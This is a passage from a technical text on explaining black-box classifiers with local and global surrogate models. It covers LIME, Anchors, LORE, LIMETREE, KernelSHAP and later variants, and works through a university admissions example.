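The choice of scale also changes how important a feature looks. For this applicant, losing F lowers the log-odds 40% as much as losing G does, but lowers the probability only 6% as much. Both figures are correct, but the probability figure is probably more useful for judging how safe this applicant's place is, and the log-odds figure for seeing how the classifier weights evidence. Most black boxes are not additive on either scale, so switching to log-odds does not generally make a linear surrogate exact.

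### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first checked whether LIME finds the features that a model uses. They trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree to classify product reviews as positive or negative, limiting each to at most 10 words per review. LIME's 10-word explanations recovered more than 90% of the words each model used, for both book and DVD reviews. This test is fairly easy because a list gets full credit for having the right words, even if their weights are wrong, and because logistic regression is already linear in log-odds.

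Ribeiro and colleagues then simulated users who had to decide whether to trust a prediction. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME, the user distrusted a prediction if removing the untrustworthy features from the linear surrogate changed the surrogate's prediction. They scored the user's decisions with F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, for four types of classifier on two data sets.

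| Explanation | Range of F1 scores |
|---|---|
| LIME | 91.8–96.7 |
| Parzen (gradient of a smooth global approximation) | 81.7–94.3 |
| Greedy (remove influential words until the prediction changes) | 45.0–58.1 |
| Random words | 14.2–14.8 |

The greedy and random lists scored low largely because of the experiment's design. Their users distrusted a prediction if even one untrustworthy word appeared in the list. A list of 10 random words has about a 94% chance of containing at least one, so users of the random lists distrusted almost every prediction. The comparison with Parzen is fairer because its users followed the same rule as LIME's. LIME's advantage over Parzen ranges from 12.6 points for logistic regression on book reviews to 1.9 points for random forests.

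One explanation is not enough to judge a whole model, so Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed submodular pick, a method for choosing which instances to show. It gives each word an importance based on its weights across all explanations. It then repeatedly adds the instance whose explanation contributes the most total importance from words not yet covered. This procedure is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

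"Why Should I Trust You?" tested whether explanations help users choose the better of two models. It added 10 artificial words that were related to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. It then collected pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were almost the same but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 percentage points. Simulated users who saw LIME explanations picked the better forest more often than those who saw greedy explanations, and submodular pick helped most when users saw only a few instances.

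The human studies used a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. A second version, trained after removing many such words, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

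Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. Each worker saw explanations of six posts, with six words in each explanation, and 100 workers saw each type of explanation. Most workers chose correctly with every type, and those shown LIME with submodular pick did best. Workers relying on held-out accuracy alone would have chosen the wrong classifier.

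In another study, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words to delete. Ten workers each produced a new classifier, five others worked on each of those, and after a third round there were 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had not seen those pages and had no training in machine learning. With submodular pick, each chain of three workers removed about 200 words and took less than 11 minutes in total.

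In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier was right on eight of these photographs and wrong on two, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations for these photographs.

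| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group answered twice without seeing explanations, and a second look at the photographs may have helped some students. The classifier also had one simple flaw that superpixels could display well. The study is good evidence that LIME can expose this kind of flaw, but it provides much less evidence about models with subtler faults or about whether people would wrongly distrust a good model.

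### Rules with a precision target

A linear surrogate doesn't show which other inputs it applies to. A reader who learns that "not" raised the score of one sentence can't tell whether it would raise the score of another. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces the linear model with an if-then rule that has a stated reliability. For the sentence "This movie is not bad.", the rule is that if a similar sentence contains both "not" and "bad", the trained model will almost always classify it as positive.

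A rule $A$ is a set of conditions that the instance $x$ satisfies. Its precision is the probability that the black box's prediction stays the same when everything outside the rule varies, and its coverage is the probability that the rule applies at all:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)}\big[\mathbb{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z)}\big[A(z)\big]$$

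$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of altered inputs, and $\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)$ is the same distribution restricted to inputs that satisfy the rule. The aim is to find the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is at least $\tau$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\tau = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

For the applicant with all four features, we can calculate the precisions exactly if the altered applicants come from the network's own distribution. Work experience (W) alone has a precision of 81%. Adding expected grades (G) raises it to 100%, because the classifier admits everyone who has both, and this rule covers 28.7% of applicants. The rules "F, E and G" and "W, F and E" also have a precision of 100%, but each covers only about 8%. The anchor is therefore "W and G" if the target precision is 95%, but W alone, which covers 35.8% of applicants,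 if the target is 80%.

For a real black box, each rule's precision is unknown, and the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the 10 most promising rules at each stage. To save queries, it samples the candidates that are hardest to tell apart until it can identify the best ones with high confidence. It returns the rule with the most coverage among those that meet the precision target. *MAnchors* (2025) describes a way to speed up this search by reusing and adapting stored rules.

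The guarantee holds only for the chosen distribution $\mathcal{D}$. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced words with similar words of the same part of speech, which keeps the sentences fairly natural. For images, they kept the superpixels in the rule and laid another photograph over the rest. They call the results "bizarre", although the images showed that the network would recognise a beagle without legs or under water. An anchor that is precise on these images may not be precise on ordinary photographs. For some models, exact methods can check an anchor against every possible input.

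Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in a study with 26 people who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Participants saw explanations and then predicted what the model would do on new cases, or chose "I don't know". In two tasks, the model used tabular data to classify people by income or by whether they would be arrested again. In the other two, it answered questions about a picture. The table gives the results after one explanation. "Precision" is the share of participants' predictions that were correct, and "coverage" is the share of cases for which they made a prediction.

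| Task | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchor | Coverage, LIME | Coverage, anchor | Seconds per prediction, LIME | Seconds per prediction, anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% | 28.5 | 13.0 |
| Rearrest | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| Picture 1 | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Picture 2 | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% | 11.1 | 3.7 |

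Anchors made people faster and usually more precise, but also much more willing to say they didn't know. Multiplying precision by coverage gives the rough share of all cases that users predicted correctly. In the income task, this was about 61% with LIME and 43% with anchors, but LIME users were wrong on about 28% of cases and anchor users almost never. Anchors are clearly better when a confident mistake would do serious harm. In the rearrest task, LIME users were just as precise and covered twice as many cases. After a second explanation, the order changed in both table tasks. LIME users were more precise for income (89.9% against 87.4%), and anchor users were more precise for rearrest (95.8% against 72.9%). With so few participants, the results for single tasks are not very stable.

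Anchors work poorly near a decision boundary, where almost any change to the instance would change the prediction. For one person with a predicted 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor needed nine conditions, including country, race, age, sex and occupation, so it applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues say a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases. An anchor also has no numerical weights, so it can't show that one condition matters more than another. For this reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that assign a number to each feature, includes anchors only as a borderline case.

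### Local trees and counterfactual rules

An anchor gives conditions that keep a decision in place, but someone refused a loan may care more about what would reverse it. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, a method that provides both. LORE fits a small decision tree around the instance and extracts from it rules that explain the decision and rules that show what would reverse it.

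To do this, LORE needs examples on both sides of the decision boundary. It generates them with a genetic algorithm, which starts from 1,000 copies of the instance and repeatedly mixes, mutates and selects them for 10 generations. Half of the population evolves towards inputs that are close to the instance and get the same decision. An input $z$ in this half has the fitness

$$\mathrm{fitness}(z) = \mathbb{1}_{f(z) = f(x)} + \big(1 - d(x,z)\big) - \mathbb{1}_{z = x}$$

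where $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1. The last term penalises exact copies of the instance. For the other half, the first term rewards inputs with the opposite decision. The final population is densest near the boundary, whereas LIME's samples can lie far from the instance.

Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 who is refused a loan. The clerk's path through the tree gives the reason, "age at most 25, clerk, and income at most 900". LORE then finds every path that ends in approval and keeps those that require the fewest changes. One requires an income above 900, and another requires a different job. Two other paths each require two changes, so LORE drops them.

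No single change leads to rejection for the admitted applicant with all four features. A tree that copied the classifier's decisions exactly would give five counterfactual rules, each with two features missing: W and F, W and E, W and G, F and G, or E and G. A list of LIME weights doesn't include these rules, and the single-flip weights don't reflect them at all.

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three datasets about people, with three types of black box on each. In six of the nine comparisons, LORE's tree agreed with the black box on the instance being explained more often than LIME's surrogate did. For random forests, agreement was 90–94% with LORE and 82–88% with LIME. For neural networks, LIME agreed more often on two of the datasets.

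The tree's average fidelity over the whole neighbourhood was 0.993, but LORE fitted the tree to those same inputs, so this figure probably overstates how well the tree would do on new ones. The counterfactuals were much less reliable. When Guidotti and colleagues made the smallest change that a counterfactual rule called for, the black box reversed its decision only 59% of the time. Other ways of generating the neighbourhood gave 35–50%. An applicant who followed LORE's advice would therefore often be refused again. Anyone with access to the black box can easily prevent this by querying it with the changed instance before giving the advice.

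LIME fits a separate linear model for each class, and its explanations of different classes may be inconsistent. If a black box gives an image a 40% probability of showing a golden retriever, a surrogate for that class alone can't show whether one other class has the remaining 60% or many classes share it. *LIMETREE* proposes a single regression tree whose leaves each contain a probability for every class of interest. Every split applies to all of the classes, so their explanations can't contradict one another.

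A large enough tree can also be exact. With $d$ components, there are $2^d$ combinations of present and missing ones, and a complete tree of depth $d$ has a leaf for each. For the admissions classifier, 16 leaves are enough to store every probability, including the 0.144 that the single-flip surrogate missed. An image with 10 superpixels needs 1,024 leaves and as many queries, and one with 20 needs more than a million of each.

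A smaller tree can match the black box exactly on one altered input per leaf. Each leaf stores the black box's output for the altered input in that leaf with the fewest missing components. Rules and counterfactuals that refer to these inputs are then correct, but the tree may differ from the black box on other inputs in the same leaf.

Both guarantees require each list of zeros and ones to correspond to exactly one input. This is true for words and superpixels but not for binned columns. In *LIMETREE*'s experiments, complete trees were exact for images but not for tables. Even for images, the guarantee covers only versions of one photograph with some patches blacked out.

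In the experiments, the trees also had higher fidelity than LIME at two-thirds of LIME's complexity. That comparison favors the trees, because it measures a tree's complexity by its depth and a linear model's by its number of weights. With 12 components, two-thirds of the maximum depth is 8, and a tree of depth 8 can have 256 leaves, compared with 12 weights for the linear model.

Eight people in a pilot study answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. They all found LIME easy to use and the tree difficult, so some had probably misread the LIME charts without noticing. Software could extract the relevant rule or counterfactual from the tree, which would remove much of the difficulty, but the pilot did not test this.

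### The Shapley kernel

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP method keeps LIME's linear model and changes only the weights on the altered copies. They showed in 2017 that one particular set of weights makes the regression return Shapley values, a concept from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. The resulting feature weights are called SHAP values.

Suppose the features are added one at a time, starting from none. A feature's contribution is the change in the output when it is added, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders. In the admissions example, adding F raises the probability by 0.001 if it comes first, by 0.251 if only G is already there, and by 0.024 if it comes last. The average over all 24 orders is 0.129.

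With $M$ features, of which $|z'|$ are present, the weight of a combination is

$$\pi(z') = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M - |z'|)}$$

For four features, the weight is 1/4 for each combination with one or three features present and 1/8 for each with two. If all or none are present, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the black box exactly at those two points. KernelSHAP samples combinations when there are too many to query, and usually replaces a missing feature with values from a background data set.

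If "missing" again means "negative", the SHAP values for the applicant with all four features are 0.382 for W, 0.129 for F, 0.076 for E and 0.410 for G. They add up to 0.997, the whole difference in the model's output between this applicant and one with no positive features. LIME's weights in the earlier fit add up to 1.376, so they aren't shares of that difference.

Even with SHAP values, the linear surrogate is inaccurate for some other applicants. For an applicant without W and F, it predicts 0.486 instead of 0.144. It also wrongly admits applicants who lack only W and E and those who lack only E and G. The earlier weighted surrogate got all 16 decisions right.

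The Shapley kernel is also not local in LIME's sense. It gives equal weight to a combination with one feature present and a combination with one feature missing, although the first is much further from the applicant. SHAP values therefore explain how the prediction differs from a baseline, while LIME's weights describe how the model behaves near the applicant. On the log-odds scale, the two methods give identical weights for this classifier, because each feature contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added.

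## How the choice of neighbourhood changes a local explanation

Two people can run LIME on the same prediction of the same black box and get different lists of features. The cause is more often the neighbourhood, meaning the altered copies of the input and the weight of each copy in the fit, than the linear model. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys 48 variants of LIME and related methods, about 30 of which change how LIME generates the copies.

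### Different runs, different features

LIME draws its copies at random, so its explanations vary from run to run. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data and used LIME 100 times to explain one prediction. Each run used 1,000 copies and listed five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs. The lasso, which LIME uses to choose features, adds to this variation because it tends to select irrelevant features early.

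Sampling the neighbourhood at random can change the order of the features in an explanation of the admissions classifier. For the applicant with all four features, the earlier weighted fit to all 16 combinations gave expected grades (G) a weight of 0.551 and work experience (W) a weight of 0.516. Suppose we instead draw copies at random, dropping each feature with probability one third and counting all copies equally. The weights approach the same values as the number of copies grows. With 100 copies, however, the gap between G and W has a standard error of about 0.040, which is larger than the gap itself, and W gets the larger weight in roughly one run in five. With 1,000 copies, that happens in about 0.3% of runs.

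More copies solve this problem, but the number needed depends on how close the features are, which nobody knows in advance. S-LIME finds the number with a statistical test. The lasso adds features one at a time, each time taking the one most correlated with what the surrogate hasn't yet explained. Before accepting the leading feature, S-LIME tests whether it would beat the runner-up again on a fresh sample. If the lead is $z$ standard errors and the test requires $z_\alpha$, the number of copies has to grow from $n$ to about

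$$n' = n \left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2$$

If 1,000 copies give a lead of 0.5 standard errors and the required lead is 1.645, S-LIME needs about 10,800 copies. If two features matter equally, no sample is large enough to separate them, so S-LIME also needs an upper limit on the number of copies. If it reaches that limit, the explanation should probably present the two features as tied.

Many of LIME's copies also contribute almost nothing. If each of an image's 50 superpixels has an even chance of staying, a typical copy loses 25. With a kernel width of 1 and a squared distance equal to the number of missing superpixels, that copy's weight is $e^{-25}$, or about $10^{-11}$. *GLIME* (2023) shows that tiny weights slow convergence and let the regression's penalty on large coefficients dominate, which pulls the explanation towards zero. GLIME instead builds the kernel into the sampling, so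 in this example it would drop each superpixel with probability 0.27 and weight all copies equally. Both procedures approach the same explanation, but GLIME needs far fewer copies.

DLIME removes the randomness altogether, so the result is the same every time. It sorts the training data into clusters, finds the cluster closest to the instance and fits the linear model to the real cases in it. The user therefore needs the training data, and *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the approximation may be bad in regions with few training points.

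Bayesian variants keep the random copies and report how uncertain the weights are. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, set out the model behind one of them, BayesLIME. It treats the black box's output for a copy $z$ as a linear function plus noise, with more noise for distant copies:

$$f(z) = z^\top \phi + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

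Here $\phi$ contains the feature weights, $\pi_x(z)$ is the kernel weight and $\sigma^2$ is the noise level. Starting from a prior that centres the feature weights on zero, the regression returns an estimate $\hat\phi$ and a matrix $V$ that describes the remaining uncertainty:

$$V = (Z^\top W Z + I)^{-1}, \qquad \hat\phi = V Z^\top W y$$

The rows of $Z$ are the copies, $W$ holds their kernel weights on its diagonal, and $y$ lists the black box's outputs. $V$ and the estimated noise give a credible interval for each feature weight, a range that contains the weight with, say, 95% probability under the model. If the intervals for features G and W overlap heavily, their order is unreliable. But the intervals only describe uncertainty within the chosen neighbourhood. With enough copies they become narrow, even if the kernel is badly chosen or the copies are unrealistic.

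### Kernel width

With more copies, LIME's weights get closer to stable values, but those values depend on the kernel width. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) explained predictions of a random forest on a wine data set. At a width of 0.1, every feature had a weight of zero, because almost the only copies that counted were those in the same bins as the instance. Raising the width from the software's default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. In the admissions example, first-time status (F) has a weight of 0.024 with an extremely narrow kernel and 0.187 with an extremely wide one.

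Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what LIME returns for a very simple black box, a linear function $f(x) = a^\top x + b$ of numerical features. They assumed normally distributed data and LIME's usual four bins per feature, with a quarter of the data in each. With many copies, the weight of feature $j$ approaches

$$\beta_j = \frac{-a_j \theta_j}{\alpha_j (1 - \alpha_j)}$$

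where $\alpha_j$ is the share of the total kernel weight inside the instance's bin, and $\theta_j$ depends on the bin's edges and the kernel width. The formula is easier to understand in an equivalent form:

$$\beta_j = a_j \,(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}})$$

Here $m_{\text{in}}$ is the kernel-weighted average of the feature inside the instance's bin and $m_{\text{out}}$ is the average outside it. If the two averages are equal, the weight is zero, however steep the slope $a_j$ is.

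This example uses a feature with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a slope of 1. The instance has the value 0.5, so it falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674. The table gives LIME's weight for different values of the kernel width $\nu$, using Garreau and von Luxburg's kernel $\exp(-\lVert x - \xi \rVert^2 / 2\nu^2)$, where $\xi$ is the instance.

| Kernel width | Average inside the bin | Average outside the bin | LIME's weight |
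|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −0.11 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| very large | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.43 |

The black box is the same in every row, but a moderate change in kernel width makes the feature disappear from the explanation or reverses its sign. In Garreau and von Luxburg's own example, the black box is $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and does not depend on the other eight features. At a width of 1, LIME gives $x_1$ a weight of 11.4 and $x_2$ a weight of −4.1, although their slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the weight of $x_2$ is zero. LIME correctly gives the eight irrelevant features weights close to zero.

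The surrogate's prediction for the instance itself is usually wrong too, and using more copies doesn't correct it. The surrogate's input is only the bin each value is in, so it predicts what the black box would return for the average value in that bin. At a width of 1, it treats 0.5 as 0.33.

For linear black boxes, this problem depends on the bins. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without bins recovers a linear model's coefficients if there are enough copies. LIME's standard software keeps the bins but measures distance on the lists of zeros and ones, so the kernel width can't change the averages inside and outside a bin. The choice of bins still matters. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes a case in which using five bins instead of four brings all the weights close to zero. This can happen to an instance with average values, because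 the middle bin of five has the same average as the rest of the data.

The theory is more reassuring for images. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), LIME's weights for a smooth model resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image, such as a blank one, to the image being explained.

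OptiLIME chooses the kernel width automatically. Wider kernels make explanations more stable but less faithful to the black box, so it searches for a width that balances the two. Mehdi and Tiwary (2024), in *Thermodynamics-inspired explanations of artificial intelligence*, change how distance is measured. If a table contains three versions of the same measurement, ordinary distance counts it three times. Their method finds the single direction that best separates copies in the predicted class from the others, measures distance along it and fixes the width at 1. Users have one less setting to tune, but the fixed width still affects the explanation. The local Bayesian network of Moreira and colleagues has a similar setting, the range over which it varies the features.

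### Copies that look nothing like the data

Deleting random words from a tweet often leaves nonsense, and painting superpixels grey produces images unlike real photographs. The black box was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, but those outputs still affect the explanation. The admissions example has a mild form of this problem. Only 15% of applicants have exactly one of the two features W and G, but half of all copies do if each feature has an even chance of being kept.

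Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2020), in *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*, try to generate more natural texts. Their method, xspells, uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained to compress a text into a short list of numbers and turn the list back into text. It converts the tweet into 500 numbers, generates 600 random points in that space and keeps the 200 closest to the tweet. It then decodes these points into texts and has the black box label each one. The surrogate is a decision tree trained on the points and their labels. The user sees up to five similar texts with the same label, up to five with a different label, and the most common words in each group.

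Lampridis and colleagues compared xspells with LIME on two data sets, one of hateful and neutral tweets and one of tweets about films. For a random forest on the first data set, average fidelity was 0.98 with xspells and 0.62 with LIME. In the other three comparisons, xspells scored 0.97–0.98 and LIME 0.89–0.92. The two methods were about equally stable.

These fidelity scores are weak evidence for realistic sampling. Lampridis and colleagues scored the tree on the same points used to train it and kept the software's default settings, which don't limit the tree's depth. Such a tree can match its training labels almost perfectly wherever the points come from. The comparison also changed both the surrogate and the sampling. The generated texts aren't always natural, and one of the similar texts for a film review reads "It has ever under trash without to a familiar". Lampridis and colleagues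 acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the autoencoder and that the method still needs to be tested with human users.

Realistic sampling also makes it harder to tell which of two features the black box uses when they usually occur together, because few realistic copies contain one without the other. With the admissions classifier, the share of copies in which W and G differ would fall from 50% to 15%.

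A model's owner can also deliberately make explanations of this kind misleading.

### When no line fits

A linear surrogate can fail even with many realistic copies and a sensible kernel width. Suppose a model predicts that a patient's risk is lowest at normal body temperature and rises in both directions. For a patient with a normal temperature, the best-fitting line is flat, so LIME gives temperature a weight of zero, although the prediction may depend on temperature more than on any other feature. The surrogate's local $R^2$, its fidelity on the copies, would also be close to zero. Without that number, a doctor can't distinguish this case from one in which temperature is irrelevant.

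In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) measured how often this matters. They explained a neural network with four hidden layers on eight data sets, using three kinds of surrogate. One was a neural decision tree, which replaces a tree's yes/no splits with gradual transitions and then adjusts them to match the black box more closely. The table shows the average local $R^2$.

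| Data set | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Covertype | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

On six of the eight data sets, the linear surrogate failed to explain almost half or more of the variation in the black box's outputs. It did worse as the network became deeper, with $R^2$ often below 0.2 for networks with at least three hidden layers. But it was the best of the three on Ames Housing, so a more flexible surrogate isn't always better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also reports that a non-linear surrogate had lower local error than LIME for three types of black box.

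The neural decision tree was less stable on most of the data sets. On Digits, its stability score was 0.82, compared with 0.98 for the linear model. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs can help, because one run may produce a particularly faithful explanation. This only helps users whose software runs the method several times and keeps the most faithful explanation. The gradual splits also make the tree harder to read, since a case no longer follows a single path to a single leaf.

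Fidelity and stability are both easy to report. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a project on energy systems, calculates the local $R^2$ for each test case and repeats each explanation ten times to see how much the weights change. LIME was very consistent for detecting faults but less so for a neural network that predicted energy use, especially near the boundaries between building types. The project averages its $R^2$ scores over all test cases, but a reader of a single explanation needs the score for that case, preferably calculated on copies the surrogate wasn't trained on.

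The choice of score matters too. Mehdi and Tiwary use one minus the absolute correlation between the surrogate's outputs and the black box's, so a surrogate whose outputs were always half as large as the black box's would get a perfect score of zero.

### Choosing the most informative copies

EAGLE, a method by Chugh and colleagues, uses the copies it has already queried to choose which to query next. It starts from BayesLIME's regression and looks for the copies that would most reduce uncertainty about the feature weights.

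The determinant of $V$ measures the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie. Adding a copy $z$ changes $V^{-1}$ to $V^{-1} + \pi_x(z)\, z z^\top$, which divides this volume measure by $1 + \pi_x(z)\, z^\top V z$. The expected information gain is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \log\left(1 + \pi_x(z)\, z^\top V z\right)$$

and EAGLE picks the copies with the largest $\pi_x(z)\, z^\top V z$. Suppose that $V$ has the entry 0.01 for W, 0.20 for F and zero for their covariance. At equal distances, a copy with only F present then scores 20 times as high as one with only W present. BayesLIME also looks for copies with a large $z^\top V z$, but leaves out the kernel weight, so it can spend queries on distant copies that hardly count.

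Chugh and colleagues compared EAGLE with eight other methods on four tabular and two image data sets, using 50 instances from each. They measured how much the top five features overlapped between runs by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share four features score 0.67. EAGLE started with 10 random copies, then repeatedly chose the best 10 from a pool of 1,000 until it had made 500 queries. Tilia, one of the methods in the table, uses a small decision tree as its surrogate, and US-LIME gives priority to copies near the decision boundary.

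| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult | Magic | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| GLIME | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| US-LIME | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Tilia | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| BayesLIME | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

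EAGLE was the most stable method on four data sets, but Tilia was more stable on COMPAS and GLIME was more stable on ImageNet. EAGLE needed 310–390 queries to reduce uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. It usually took 60–240 queries to catch up with BayesLIME on a separate measure of how consistent the signs and ranks of the weights were.

Chugh and colleagues also prove that the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of features, assuming that the black box is linear around the instance, apart from random noise. EAGLE also relies on a linear model with noise to choose copies. The black box's outputs don't appear in the formula for $V$, so EAGLE would rank the same pool of copies in the same order for any black box. It can't detect a curved boundary and send more queries there. The main experiments measure stability and uncertainty, so they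 don't show whether EAGLE's surrogates match the black box any better.

EAGLE is also much slower than LIME. On COMPAS, an explanation with 500 queries took 8.2 seconds with EAGLE, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 0.11 with LIME. At that rate, LIME could make about 40,000 queries in the time EAGLE takes to make 500, and Chugh and colleagues didn't test whether the extra queries would make LIME as stable as EAGLE. EAGLE makes most sense when each query is slow or expensive.

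### Which remedies hold up

Knab and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate variants of LIME. Half of the variants have no public code, and many papers compare a new method only with the original LIME. The two comparisons from 2026 cover more methods, but each comes from researchers proposing their own. Four methods appear in both comparisons. The table averages results over the eight data sets of Bouyahia and Kalogeratos and the four tabular ones of Chugh and colleagues. BayLIME, another Bayesian variant, lets users add prior knowledge about the feature weights.

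| Method | Local $R^2$ (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos) | Cosine similarity between runs (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos) | Overlap of top five (Chugh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| GLIME | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| BayLIME | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| DLIME | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

LIME looks almost perfectly stable in the comparison that uses cosine similarity and fairly unstable in the one that uses the overlap score, partly because cosine similarity changes little when the ranking of features changes. Swapping the admissions weights of W and G changes which feature is most important, but the old and new weights still have a cosine similarity of 0.998. The overlap score is therefore more informative for anyone who reads explanations as rankings.

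A method that returns identical weights every time scores 1 on both measures, so the choice of measure can't explain DLIME's results. Chugh and colleagues must have tested a version with some randomness left in it. Even when DLIME was perfectly stable, its fidelity was no better than LIME's. BayLIME was about as stable as LIME in one comparison and less stable in the other. A Bayesian regression without useful prior knowledge therefore doesn't seem to stabilise the weights, although it does show how uncertain they are.

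GLIME had higher fidelity than LIME on all eight of Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's data sets, which makes local sampling one of the better-supported changes. GLIME's stability is less certain, since LIME was more stable on all four of Chugh and colleagues' tabular data sets. The evidence on US-LIME's stability conflicts. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes it as more stable than conventional methods, but Chugh and colleagues found it less stable than LIME on the same four data sets.

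The results for realistic sampling are mixed. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested MeLIME, which can draw copies from several kinds of generative model, and GMM-LIME, which draws them from clusters fitted to the training data. MeLIME had higher fidelity than LIME on five of the eight data sets, while GMM-LIME did so on only one. Replacing the linear model brought the largest gains in fidelity, but the neural decision tree's $R^2$ was still only 0.52 on Wine and 0.58 on Digits.

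## Fitting one simple model to the whole black box

A bank that used local surrogates to learn how its model treats borrowers in general would have to read many explanations and find a way to combine them. A global surrogate gives the bank one readable model instead.

### The basic procedure

Pastor's *Post-modeling Explainability* lists the steps of the basic method for university students. The user chooses a set of inputs, labels them with the black box's outputs, fits a readable model to them, measures how closely it matches the black box, and then reads it. The inputs can be the black box's training data or new, unlabelled data with a similar distribution.

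The fidelity score should come from held-out inputs, because a deep tree can memorise its training data. The held-out set also has to be fairly large. With 200 cases and a fidelity of 95%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

The university admissions classifier is small enough to compare several possible surrogates exactly. Its features are work experience (W), first-time status (F), the entrance exam (E) and expected grades (G).

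| Surrogate | Fidelity, each combination counted once | Fidelity, weighted by frequency | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 62.5% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| Admit if G | 75.0% | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| Admit if W | 75.0% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Admit if at least three of the four | 93.8% | 94.4% | 92.8% |
| Admit if W and G | 87.5% | 99.0% | 97.2% |

The best surrogate depends on the choice of inputs. The "at least three" rule is wrong about only one of the 16 combinations, applicants with W and G but neither F nor E. But that combination accounts for 5.6% of applicants, so the two-feature rule is much better on a realistic sample.

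### TREPAN

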